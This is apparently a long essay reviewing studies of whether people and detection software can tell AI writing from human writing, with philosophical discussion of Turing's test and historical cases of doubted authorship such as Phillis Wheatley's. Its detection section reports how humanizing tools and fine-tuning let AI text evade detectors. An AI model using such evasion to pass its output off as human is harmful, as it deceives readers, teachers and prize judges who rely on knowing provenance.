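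Participants seem to have been looking for the traits of an older model. They still treated longer answers as a sign of AI, which had been right for GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers weren't longer than people's. The useful signs were now dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors, and participants made little use of either. Frequent chatbot users did give these features the right weight when they were looking for the AI answer.

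GPT-5 was also a better judge than the human participants, with scores above 2 in both tasks, but not all language models judge well. GPT-4 had done worse than people, and when it had to find the human answer, it chose the AI one more than half the time. In *Human or Machine?*, nine AI models judged the spoken dialogues and averaged only 45%.

### Readers with practice

If lay readers are overlooking real differences, practice should help. The clearest evidence that it does comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers collected English non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had language models write articles with the same titles and subtitles. Annotators then labelled each article as human or AI and explained why.

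Four annotators who rarely used language models, or used them only for things other than writing, judged 60 articles. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, but they were confident in their answers. Five others who often used the models for writing and editing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 3% of the human ones in the same set, without any training or feedback.

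These five then read 240 more articles. Some came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-Pro, and Russell and colleagues had paraphrased or "humanized" others to try to remove the marks of AI writing. Across all 300 articles, the five's majority vote was wrong about one. They relied partly on words that the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", but also on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Inexperienced annotators took any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true.

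The panel's combined vote was more accurate than its individual members. One of the five caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-Pro articles and none of the humanized ones, because this annotator took informality as a sign of a human author. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that contained Claude's. Five people are also too few to show how common readers this accurate are. The experiment does show that, for these models and this kind of article, a small panel of practised readers could tell AI output from human work.

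Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that frequent chatbot users were no better than anyone else at picking out the human. Both findings can be true, because asking a chatbot questions is different practice from editing its prose for a living. A persona that types short messages in slang also shows fewer of the habits that Russell's annotators had learned to spot than an article of several hundred words does.

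Practised readers also judge quality differently from the general public. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts by writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with excerpts by three AI models. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and imitated one of fifty prize-winning authors, such as Annie Ernaux and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without labels, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. They included 28 people from the writing programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public.

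At first the models worked only from a prompt with instructions and examples. The trained readers preferred the human excerpt on both counts. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, which means these readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, by the conversion that fits the paper's other results. The general readers slightly preferred the AI's writing, but they barely agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell what standard they were applying.

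The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for thirty of the authors, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. The trained readers reversed their preference, choosing the AI excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for style. The general readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time. The median cost was $81 per author.

This experiment provides the strongest evidence of any here for the claim about quality, because both the judges and the human competitors were skilled. But the competitors wrote only short excerpts in someone else's style, and neither Ernaux nor Rushdie was among them. The experiment is also evidence against the claim that AI and human work can't be told apart, even though nobody had to identify the AI's excerpt. Someone who knew that the fine-tuned model was the better mimic could have found its excerpt in about three pairs out of four by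 asking a trained reader which one sounded more like the author.

### Detection software

A detector can miss AI text (a false negative) or flag human text (a false positive). The user can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) measures both for three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and for an open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model. The 1,992 passages came from news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The AI passages came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

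Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on passages of medium length or longer. It did slightly worse on short passages, and it could still detect AI text rewritten with StealthGPT, a tool for evading detection. OriginalityAI and GPTZero did well on longer passages but were unsuitable for texts under fifty words, and both could miss AI text rewritten with StealthGPT. Jabarian and Imas judged the RoBERTa detector unfit for any serious use. Only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% while reliably detecting AI text.

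Pangram could not have done so well on the longer passages unless the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI passages was close to 1. So ordinary chatbot prose in these genres was almost completely distinguishable from the human samples, regardless of whether lay readers could tell them apart.

Even if all 1,992 passages had been written by humans and Pangram had flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be about 0.15%, or 15 honest essays in every 10,000. The rate may be higher for kinds of writers the sample did not include.

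Detectors do worse when someone tries to evade them. Russell and colleagues tested several on their humanized o1-Pro articles. Pangram caught 90%, GPTZero 47% and the open-source detector Binoculars 7%. Fine-tuning was even more effective at evading detection. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts that models wrote from a prompt and 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. GPTZero's figure fell from 91% to zero.

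The trained readers perceived a difference between the AI and human excerpts that Pangram missed. Their 74% preference for the AI's style would be impossible if the two sets of excerpts were alike, so fine-tuning had not made the AI's excerpts indistinguishable from human work.

Longer AI-generated works may differ from human ones in ways that no change of style would remove. 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because its stupid and bad* describes research from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind on more than 50,000 AI-generated short stories. The researchers found that AI stories explain their themes too much and "favor tidy, single-track plots", while human ones leave the characters' choices more morally ambiguous and handle time in more complex ways. They also found traits specific to each developer's models, such as GPT's frequent use of dream sequences. A model that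 can imitate a novelist for 450 words might still be easy to recognise over a whole story.

### When the human samples contain AI text

These accuracy figures all depend on texts that somebody has labelled "human". Until late 2022, researchers could collect such texts from almost any publication. That method is no longer reliable, because authors now use language models to draft and edit work published under their own names.

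TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing as rewritten machine*, from September 2026, reports an analysis of 18,989 scientific abstracts from 2019 to 2026 by the computational linguist Fırat Mıhcı. Mıhcı counted words that language models tend to overuse, such as "intricate", "showcase" and "underscore". After late 2022, their frequency per 10,000 words rose from 1.9 to 14.0 in computational linguistics, from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience, and from 0.9 to 1.3 in mathematics, where the rise could be chance. Mıhcı founded the company HumanizeMy.ai and so may have a commercial interest in the subject, but others can easily repeat a word count.

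The effect on detection can be worked out. Suppose that a share q of the texts labelled "human" really came from the machine. The sample then follows the distribution

H′ = (1 − q)H + qM,

where H stands for real human writing and M for the machine's. Subtracting M gives H′ − M = (1 − q)(H − M), so the distance between the "human" sample and the machine shrinks to (1 − q) × TV. If the true TV is 0.9 and one "human" text in five is really the machine's, the measured distance is 0.72. The best possible accuracy, scored against those labels, drops from 95% to 86%. Neither people nor the machine have changed how they write. The observer loses marks for calling machine texts machine-made.

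These words could also have become more common because people who read a lot of AI prose pick up its vocabulary and use it in sentences they write themselves. In that case, human writing itself has moved closer to AI writing, and the two have become harder to tell apart. Mıhcı's word counts cannot separate these two causes, and both may contribute. The vocabulary also changes over time. "Delve" appeared in 2.75% of the abstracts from 2024 but in only 0.12% of those from the incomplete 2026 sample.

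Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by using only texts from before late 2022, but then they are comparing AI output with how people used to write. A detector trained on those texts may flag a person who has picked up vocabulary that has spread since then. Commissioning new work under supervision is more reliable but much more expensive.

### How old the tested models are

Experiments take months to run and publish, and developers release new models faster than that. The models in these experiments were already old by the end of 2026.

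| Experiment | Newest model whose output it tested | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT-3.5 | November 2022 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 |
| Russell and colleagues | o1-Pro | December 2024 |
| Jones and Bergen, five minutes | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 |
| Jabarian and Imas | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Jones and Bergen, fifteen minutes | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
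| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5 | August 2025 |

By December 2026 GPT-5 was sixteen months old, and OpenAI had replaced it with later models. The results for ChatGPT-3.5 are history.

Lay readers often find newer models' output harder to identify. The Japanese students did much worse with GPT-5's haiku than with LLaMA-2's, and Zhao's participants did worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. But in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which simulated group discussions on social media, participants spotted GPT-4o's discussions more easily than those of the slightly older Llama 3 70B. Instructions can also matter more than the model. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and without it GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

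Lay readers probably still do poorly with short texts, since there is little reason to think newer models are easier for them to spot. It is less certain that Russell's annotators and Pangram would still be as accurate. They relied on patterns in the output of particular models in 2024 and early 2025, which developers have had time and reason to remove. But practised readers have also had time to learn the patterns of newer models, and detection companies have been able to train their software on those models' output.

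## How the observer's idea of a human shapes the verdict

Whether a poem seems human depends on both the poem and its reader, but the reader's verdict does not change who wrote it. GPT-5 wrote the haiku about frost, and that would still be true if every student had marked it "human". A verdict about who made a work can therefore be wrong, and the work's provenance can reveal the error.

It is less obvious whether thinking depends on an observer. Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if its correct application depends on how suitable observers respond. "Funny" is a plausible example, since a joke that no suitable audience could find funny is not funny. If thinking were like this, anything that seemed to think, to the right observers in the right conditions, would be thinking. A result about what people can tell apart could then also support the claim about makers.

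### Turing's "emotional concept"

Turing came close to this view in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where he called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing's properties. People who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour, he argued, are little tempted to see intelligence in it, so one person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, did not.

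Turing then described a small experiment in which a weak chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room. The opponent is either another weak player or someone following a written chess program with pencil and paper. Turing had tried something similar, and thought the player might find it hard to tell which opponent it was. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot identifies this experiment as the first version of the imitation game.

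Commentators usually interpret the test in one of two other ways. On the behaviourist reading, a machine that behaves intelligently is intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. On the inductive reading, which the philosopher James Moor defended, intelligence consists of inner processes, and passing the test is good evidence that a machine has them.

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, rejects both the behaviourist and the inductive readings. A behaviourist could set the machine a series of tasks, without a human rival or an interrogator to deceive. Fooling the interrogator is also a poor measure of the machine's behaviour, because the interrogator may be gullible. Against the inductive reading, Proudfoot cites a 1952 radio discussion in which the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood Turing's test, nobody was allowed to "go behind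 the scenes" and criticise the machine's method. Turing did not object. This is weaker evidence than Proudfoot suggests, because an examiner who marks only the answers may still be trying to find out what the candidate understands.

Proudfoot instead argues in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022) that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, in the actual world and in an imitation game open to any topic. It appears intelligent if it fools interrogators at least as often as a man does when he imitates a woman. "In the actual world" excludes an imaginary machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation, because nobody could build one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail the test.

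Some scholars think Turing used "emotional" as a warning. Peter Millican, for example, takes the 1948 passage to be about overcoming prejudice against machines. Turing did dismiss some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional". But Proudfoot replies that the result of the imitation game depends on whether the interrogator imagines intelligence in the machine. It would be strange for Turing to build a test around a response he considered a mistake.

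Not every observer's verdict counts under the criterion, either. In *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, Proudfoot (2014) compares intelligence with colour and beauty, which many philosophers regard as response-dependent. On their view, something is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, so a man in tinted glasses can be wrong about whether something is red.

### Wheeler's objection

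Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees with Proudfoot that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, but argues that she has chosen the wrong version of the idea. On her version, which Wheeler calls the transparency model, having a property is just producing the right response in the right observers. Red may be a property of this kind.

Wheeler prefers what he calls the reference-fixing model, on which our responses only pick out the thing we are talking about. People first identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted, but something is water because it is H2O. Fool's gold produces the same response as gold in many people, but it isn't gold. In the same way, an interrogator's verdict would pick out a machine as probably intelligent, but its inner computational organisation would determine whether it really was intelligent.

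Wheeler's main argument concerns experts, such as an engineer who understands how a machine works and therefore denies that it is intelligent, even though it has passed the test. Wheeler thinks Turing would have called her mistaken. On the transparency model, her only possible mistake is disagreeing with people who know less than she does. On the reference-fixing model, she can be wrong about whether the machine has the organisation that constitutes intelligence. Wheeler also suspects that the transparency model is circular, because it explains intelligence in terms of judgments that only an intelligent being could make.

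Wheeler's model is the more plausible account of thinking, because it allows that we could discover everyone was fooled. It is less clearly Turing's own view. In the 1952 discussion, Turing said that once one sees cause and effect at work in the brain, one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work", which fits Proudfoot's reading well. Wheeler's model also makes the test much less convenient, because somebody would have to work out which computational organisation counts, and Wheeler leaves that open.

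The two models lead to different conclusions about GPT-4.5. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73% of its games against a human rival, and men imitating women would probably not do better. If the interrogators were average and five minutes is long enough, Proudfoot's criterion implies that GPT-4.5 thinks. On Wheeler's model, the result justifies only a presumption that it thinks, which later research on the network could overturn.

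Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only about half as often. The same network might therefore meet Proudfoot's criterion with one set of instructions and fail it with another. These outcomes would be consistent, since a machine that fails the criterion may still think, but they suggest that the criterion measures how a machine presents itself as well as any underlying ability.

### Who is the average interrogator?

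Turing said little about the interrogator except that he should not be an expert on machines, so interrogators may have very different ideas of how humans write. Suppose a program makes a lot of typing errors, and that interrogators who associate errors with people pick it as the human in 80% of games, while those who associate errors with low-quality software pick it in 30%. With equal numbers of both kinds, the program wins 55% of its games. If one interrogator in five associates errors with people, it wins 40%, and if four in five do, 70%.

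The program behaves the same way in all three cases, and only the mix of interrogators changes. The 55% also does not describe any individual interrogator. A researcher can report a group's average, but it may not hold for another university, country or decade.

Choosing better interrogators does not solve this problem unless we have an independent way to tell who is better. Wheeler cites the philosopher Crispin Wright's warning that if we defined the right observers as the ones who get the answer right, everything would count as response-dependent and the definition would be uninformative.

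The design of the game can remove some kinds of bias. In early contests for the Loebner Prize, a competition for chatbots, judges would rather mistake a person for a machine than be fooled by a machine. When a judge must choose which of two witnesses is human, this suspicion does little harm because it applies to both. A wrong idea of what people are like does more harm because it can favour one witness over the other. A judge who thinks people never use semicolons will choose a machine that avoids them over a human who uses them.

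### Misleading cues

Chen and colleagues describe 2023 work in which Jakesch and colleagues asked people to judge short self-descriptions. Readers treated first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. These cues were unreliable, and people used them so predictably that an AI system could exploit them.

That experiment is out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the weakness it exposed does not depend on a particular model. People do write "I" and mention their mothers, but so do models trained on their writing. A cue helps to tell two sources apart only if one produces it more often. Readers seem to have relied on what is typical of people without considering whether it is rarer in machine writing.

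Observers' ideas about humans also shape how they judge pictures. Miller and colleagues found that AI-generated faces looked real because they had the features people took as signs of a real face. The people who made the most errors were the most confident. In studies of art, viewers have associated pictures of recognisable things with human artists and abstract pictures with machines, so a person's abstract painting is more likely to be mistaken for a machine's, however good it is.

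### People think a human made what they like

Observers' enjoyment is also related to their verdicts. Chen and colleagues used the AI Art Turing Test, whose respondents named a favourite picture at the end. The 9,152 respondents who had also judged their favourite called it human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.

Some people say "human" more readily than others, and some pictures look human to almost everyone. Chen and colleagues allowed for both with the model

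J = βF + α + γ + error.

Here J is 1 if a respondent called a picture human-made and 0 if not, and F is 1 if the picture was that respondent's favourite and 0 if not. α is the respondent's general tendency to answer "human", and γ is how human the picture looks to respondents in general. β is the remaining difference associated with the picture being the favourite, which was 22.1 percentage points.

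The difference was positive for all fifty pictures. Few people thought *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture, was human-made, but 22% of those who liked it best did, compared with 9% of the rest. Recognition of famous paintings does not explain the difference, which was 22.6 points among respondents who had seen none of the pictures before, and about the same for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

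People were about 21 points more accurate than usual when their favourite picture was human-made and about 21 points less accurate when it was AI-made, so liking a picture did not make them better judges of who had made it. Looking for technical errors, such as badly drawn hands, did not help either. Respondents who said this was their main strategy showed a difference of 23.4 points, almost the same as those who said they judged good or creative art to be human.

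A low opinion of AI art did not prevent this effect. The respondents with the lowest opinion were the most accurate group overall, at 63.9%. Yet 47% of them chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those thought a person had made it. Among respondents with the highest opinion of AI art, 60% chose an AI picture, and 56% of those thought it was human-made. Part of the difference between 80% and 56% arose because people who disliked AI art chose AI pictures that looked human-made to everyone.

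Chen and colleagues found the same link in Porter and Machery's poetry data, where readers rated the poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale was associated with an 11.5 percentage point rise in the chance that a reader would answer "human". But the AI poems were rated higher on average (5.30, against 4.18 for the human poems), so a high rating was a misleading sign of human authorship.

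If the link also holds for differences between poems, the AI poems' lead of 1.12 rating points should, by a rough calculation, have given them a lead of about 13 percentage points in "human" verdicts. Readers called 61% of the AI poems human and 55% of the human ones, a lead of only six points. They may therefore have noticed some real signs of human authorship, but not enough to outweigh their preference for the AI poems.

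### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations of the link. One is that people like a picture more because they think a person made it. This would explain why the difference was largest (24.8 points) among those who most disliked AI art and smallest (16.6 points) among those who most liked it.

Enjoyment may instead affect belief. People who think art requires a mind with feelings and intentions may take being moved as evidence of such a mind. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. It would explain why the link remained strong among people who admire AI art. Some respondents gave such reasons for their verdicts, saying for example that a picture seemed "to have artistic vision". But only 1.7% of the explanations for pictures and 8.5% of those for poems used words about beauty, emotion or meaning.

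Both judgments might also have a common cause. A viewer who senses intention in a picture might like it more and, separately, think a person made it. Recognising a famous painting would have the same two effects, but the results for unfamiliar and AI-made pictures show that recognition cannot be the main cause.

The remaining possibility is that people want their answers to be consistent. A reader who has called a poem beautiful may be reluctant to say that a program wrote it.

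The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody controlled what the participants liked or believed. The order of the questions does not help, because a reader may suspect a machine from the first line, enjoy the poem less as a result, and report the suspicion only after giving a low rating. In an earlier experiment with 65 people, Chamberlain and colleagues varied whether participants first rated images or first said who had made them, and the order made no difference. That result is compatible with ratings influencing guesses, with guesses influencing ratings, and with participants wanting their answers to be consistent.

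Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could help show whether people treat their pleasure in a picture as evidence that a human made it, or enjoy it more because they already believe a human made it. Researchers might, for example, play pleasant music while people look at pictures, and remind only half of them that music can lift their mood. If people use their pleasure as evidence, the reminder should weaken the link between pleasure and belief, because they would realise that some of the pleasure comes from the music. If belief drives enjoyment, the reminder should change little.

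Whatever its cause, the link between enjoying a poem and calling it human matters for claims that people cannot tell AI work from human work. A developer who makes a model's poems more enjoyable may also make readers more likely to call them human, even if the poems become no more like what people write. A high rate of "human" verdicts can therefore partly reflect how much readers enjoyed the work.

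### The human premium

The evidence that belief can affect enjoyment is firmer, because researchers can change what people believe by changing a label. In experiments that Chen and colleagues review, people rated the same paintings lower for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when they were labeled as made by AI. This human premium, the higher rating people give a work when they believe a person made it, also appears with music. It appeared even when participants said they could not tell the human and AI works apart.

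In Porter and Machery's experiment, participants who were told that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those who were told that an AI program had. Some of this difference may be due to the poets' reputations, because the human label included the poet's name. Participants who received no label rated the poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than those they believed to be AI-generated.

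That second figure shows a problem with blind comparisons of quality. Readers still form beliefs about who wrote a work when the labels are removed, and these beliefs may affect their ratings. The premium may favor an AI poem that passes for human over a human poem that seems mechanical. Equal ratings in a blind test therefore don't measure quality alone, even by the readers' own standard.

### Dawkins and Claude

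In *When Dawkins met Claude* (May 2026), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins drew a conclusion about Anthropic's chatbot Claude from how its output struck him. He restated Turing's test as a test of consciousness. In his version, if you question a machine remotely, rigorously and at length and still think it is human, you can consider it conscious, and the more searching the questions, the more confident you should be. Dawkins had asked Claude for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, one of Turing's examples, and received a fine one in seconds, followed by versions in the styles of Burns, Keats and others. He asked what more it could take to convince people that such machines are conscious.

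This was not Turing's test, because Dawkins knew from the start that he was talking to a machine, and no human answered alongside it. Turing was also asking about thinking, and held that one could answer that question without first solving the mysteries of consciousness. Defector's *The Claude Delusion* adds that "nearly two days" of chat hardly meets Dawkins's own demand for a prolonged and searching interrogation.

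Dawkins writes that he totally forgets systems like Claude are machines, and that when he suspects Claude may not be conscious, he keeps quiet for fear of hurting its feelings. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*. It is good evidence of how Claude affects Dawkins, but it is evidence that Claude is conscious only if such feelings tend to arise in response to conscious beings and not to systems trained on conscious beings' conversations.

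The biologist Jerry Coyne had a similar experience but concluded that such programs are not conscious. In *Dawkins* (2026), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he describes asking the chatbot Grok for a Shakespearean sonnet and getting one far better than he could have written. He argues that consciousness requires subjective sensations such as pain or joy, which a program surely lacks, and that people programmed these systems to write like this. Turing imagined a similar disagreement in 1948, between two men who viewed the same machine differently because one of them knew its rules. But Coyne knows only in outline how Grok works, which is not enough to rule out sensations.

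Häggström partly defends Dawkins, using Turing's reply to Jefferson about other minds. Turing remarked that people usually settle whether others think by "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Dawkins extends this convention to Claude. The usual objection is that other people have brains like ours and Claude does not. Häggström replies that human brains are alike in several ways, including that they are biological, material and capable of computation, and nobody knows which of these matters for consciousness. This is a good reason not to be certain that Claude lacks consciousness, but it is no reason to think that Claude has it, and the sonnets add little evidence.

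### Can a machine stop passing the test?

Dawkins accuses his opponents of "a hasty scramble to move the goalposts" now that machines can pass Turing's test. He has a point against anyone who accepted the test until a machine passed it and then rejected it for that reason alone. But observers such as teachers and editors now judge every day whether a person or a program wrote a text, and many have learned to recognise programs' favourite words, flattery and needless summaries. The same machine may therefore pass the test one year and fail it the next under the same rules.

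If readers learn to tell AI works from human ones, that refutes only the stronger claims that the works were indistinguishable. Suppose that in 2024 a group of readers could only guess which texts in a stored set were AI-made. In 2026, after practice with other texts, they get 75% right on new samples from the same two sources. It is still true that these readers could not tell the texts apart in 2024, though they have since learned to tell such texts apart. But the later result shows that the two sources differ considerably, and they differed just as much in 2024. A claim made then that nobody could ever tell the texts apart would have been false from the beginning.

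A finding that people can tell AI work from human work needs a date too, because developers can train the next model to drop the habits readers have learned to spot.

The consequences for Proudfoot's criterion are more serious. If the average interrogator means whoever is average at the time, a machine might satisfy the criterion in 2025 and fail it in 2027, though nothing inside it had changed. Failing the test proves nothing, so her criterion would not imply that the machine had stopped thinking. But it would be odd if the grounds for saying that it thinks could disappear because people had noticed how often it uses the word "delve". Fixing the average at a particular date would avoid this, but would require a reason why the people of that year should decide. This is less of a problem for Wheeler's model, in which the first verdict is provisional.

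Even on Wheeler's model, learning to recognise a machine's style would not by itself be a reason to withdraw that verdict. A listener who recognises a foreign accent can tell where the speaker comes from, but not whether the speaker thinks. Similarly, a reader who recognises Claude's prose knows only who wrote it. If failing to notice the difference was weak evidence that Claude has a mind, noticing it is equally weak evidence against.

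## Human authors whose authorship was doubted

An observer with a wrong idea of how humans write can misjudge a person as easily as a machine. The Japanese students who read GPT-5's haiku also marked the prize-winning human haiku "AI" in 69 of 144 verdicts. These mistakes did not harm the poets, because they were made in an experiment. Other writers have had to persuade the public that they wrote their own work, in some cases because readers had already decided who could have written it.

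### Phillis Wheatley

In July 1761 a slave ship called the *Phillis* brought a girl of about seven, who spoke no English, to Boston. Susanna Wheatley, a prosperous tailor's wife, acquired her as a house servant and named her after the ship. The Wheatleys' daughter Mary taught her to read and tutored her in Latin and the Bible. When Phillis was thirteen or fourteen, a Rhode Island newspaper printed one of her poems.

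In *Phillis Wheatley on Trial*, the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates (2003) describes how doubts about Wheatley's authorship grew with her fame. Many white readers found it hard to believe that a Black person could write poetry, and philosophers such as David Hume thought Black people were a different species. When the Wheatley family tried to publish her poems as a book, they could not get enough advance orders to satisfy a printer.

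In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians signed a statement assuring "the World" that Phillis Wheatley had, "as we verily believe", written her poems. The signers included the governor of Massachusetts, Thomas Hutchinson, and the merchant John Hancock, and a majority of them owned slaves. They added that "some of the best judges" had examined her, and that she was "thought qualified to write them".

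Possible buyers wanted to know whether Wheatley had written the poems, which is a question about provenance. Gates thinks the signers were also answering a larger question, whether a Black person could produce literature at all. If Wheatley wrote the poems, the answer to the larger question is yes. Her doubters started from the larger question instead. They were sure that no African could write such poems, so they concluded that she had not, without needing any evidence about how the poems were written.

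The Bostonians answered that reasoning by calling Wheatley "qualified to write them". Showing that she could have written the poems does not prove that she did, but it removes what was probably the main reason for doubting it. Even so, no American publisher would take the manuscript. Archibald Bell published it in London in September 1773, and newspaper advertisements cited the Bostonians' statement as proof that Wheatley was the "real Author". Voltaire wrote to a correspondent that she had proved Black people could write poetry.

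### Did the examination take place?

Gates pictures Wheatley walking into a room, perhaps in Boston's town hall, and facing the eighteen men in a semicircle. He makes clear that he imagined the scene and that nobody left a transcript.

Some historians doubt that this meeting took place. J. L. Bell (2011), in *One of the oddest oral examinations on record*, argues that Gates based the idea on a single document, which William Robinson, the scholar whose research Gates relied on, had interpreted differently. Bell trusts that Robinson would have reprinted any report of a formal examination. *Constitutional Voices* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that Wheatley's biographer Vincent Carretta suspects the signers belonged to the same wealthy circle as her owners and became convinced of her authorship by meeting her over time. The historian of science Peter Galison, in *21 July 1773*, treats the examination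 as real but adds that almost all the signers already knew her or her work well.

The statement fits either account, because the signers wrote that some of the best judges had examined Wheatley but did not name the judges or describe a meeting. The examination Gates imagines resembles the one Turing proposed for a machine that writes sonnets, in which the examiner asks the poet about the choice of words. If Carretta is right, the signers had better evidence than one interview could provide, because they had many chances to notice if Wheatley could not talk about her own poems.

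### Jefferson's dismissal

Thomas Jefferson dismissed Wheatley in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, published in America in 1787. Religion had produced Wheatley, he wrote, but it "could not produce a poet", and the poems under her name were "below the dignity of criticism". In Gates's reading, Jefferson thought the Bostonians had missed the point, because they had vouched for who wrote the poems and he was asking whether the poems were genuine poetry.

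Jefferson then used his opinion of the poems to support a claim about their author. He argued that Epictetus, Terence and Phaedrus had also been slaves but were white, so the difference must lie in nature and not in slavery. This is a poor argument even if one accepts his opinion of the poems, because one young woman's verse can't show what a whole population can write. His opinion was also open to dispute. George Washington had written to Wheatley in 1776 that an ode of hers gave "striking proof" of her poetical talents, though the ode flattered him.

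A reader who held both kinds of doubt would never have to admit that Wheatley, a Black woman, was a poet. Such a reader could credit any admired poem to someone else and deny that anything she had written was real poetry.

Several twentieth-century Black critics also thought little of Wheatley's poems, though for different reasons and without doubting that she wrote them. Wallace Thurman called her "a third-rate imitation" of Alexander Pope in 1928, and another critic called her "a clever imitator, nothing more". Critics make the same complaint about poems by language models. People have long made it about human poets, whether or not it is fair to Wheatley, so a derivative style is weak evidence that a machine wrote a poem.

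### Enslaved authors and inventors in law

American law did not always give enslaved people rights in what they made. In September 2024, a US appeals court heard *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about copyright in a picture generated by a computer program. Judge Robert Wilkins asked the government's lawyer whether enslaved people had been granted copyright, and the lawyer did not know.

Mostly IP History's *Were Works by Slaves Eligible for Copyright?* (2024) reports that Frederick Douglass registered the copyright in his *Narrative* in his own name on 14 May 1845, when he was still legally a runaway slave. The registration shows little about whether a court would have upheld his copyright. An applicant only had to hand in a printed title page and pay a fee, and the court clerks kept the fees as income, so they had little reason to refuse anyone. There is no known challenge to such a registration.

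Patent applicants had to swear that they were the inventor. In the late 1850s a slaveholder tried to patent an enslaved person's invention, and the application failed because the slaveholder could not properly swear to having invented it. According to H. E. Baker, a Black examiner at the Patent Office in the 1880s, the enslaved inventor could not have obtained the patent either, because a patent was a contract and the law did not allow slaves to make contracts.

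In *Thaler*, the government argued that copyright law assumes a human author, partly because it refers to authors' heirs and to their ability to sign contracts. Mostly IP History notes that such arguments are awkward to apply to slavery. An enslaved writer could be the author of a book without being able to make a contract, so a lack of legal rights is a poor guide to who can write a book.

### People taken for machines

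Judges in Turing-test contests have also mistaken people for machines. This is known as the confederate effect, because the hidden humans are called confederates. At the Loebner Prize contest at the University of Surrey in 2003, the confederates were a man and a woman, and judges rated how human each hidden partner seemed. Two judges rated the woman "definitely a machine" and two gave the man the same rating, including one judge who gave it to both. People who later analysed the transcripts took the man for a woman and the woman for a man, the same mistakes that the man in Turing's original game tries to cause.

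The judges in these contests could not see the confederates and had no reason to think badly of them. They knew that some of their partners were programs, and they had some idea of how people chat. This was enough to make them wrongly certain that a confederate was a program, so a person can be judged not to be human without anyone being prejudiced against a group.

In the newer three-party games, an interrogator who picked GPT-4.5 as the human necessarily labelled the real person the machine. This happened in 73% of games when GPT-4.5 used the persona. But those interrogators had to choose one of the two, and may have thought that both seemed human. The Surrey judges went further by calling a person definitely a machine.

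### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In 2026 two literary prizes had to decide whether to believe their winners' claims of authorship. The first was the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a competition for unpublished fiction run by the Commonwealth Foundation. In May the London magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners on its website, including the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad. According to Compact's *The AI Serpent in the Literary Grove*, Sharma Taylor, the judge who selected the story, praised its language as "sublime—precise yet richly evocative".

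Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, ran the story through the detector Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-generated. On 18 May he posted that an apparently AI-generated story had won the regional prize "in a Turing Test of sorts", as quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Other readers pointed to stylistic features they associated with AI. Pangram also flagged the stories of two other regional winners, according to Scroll.in.

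The Foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), replied the next day in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI. Farook wrote that the prize would have to operate on "the principle of trust" until somebody developed a reliable detection method that could also be used on unpublished fiction.

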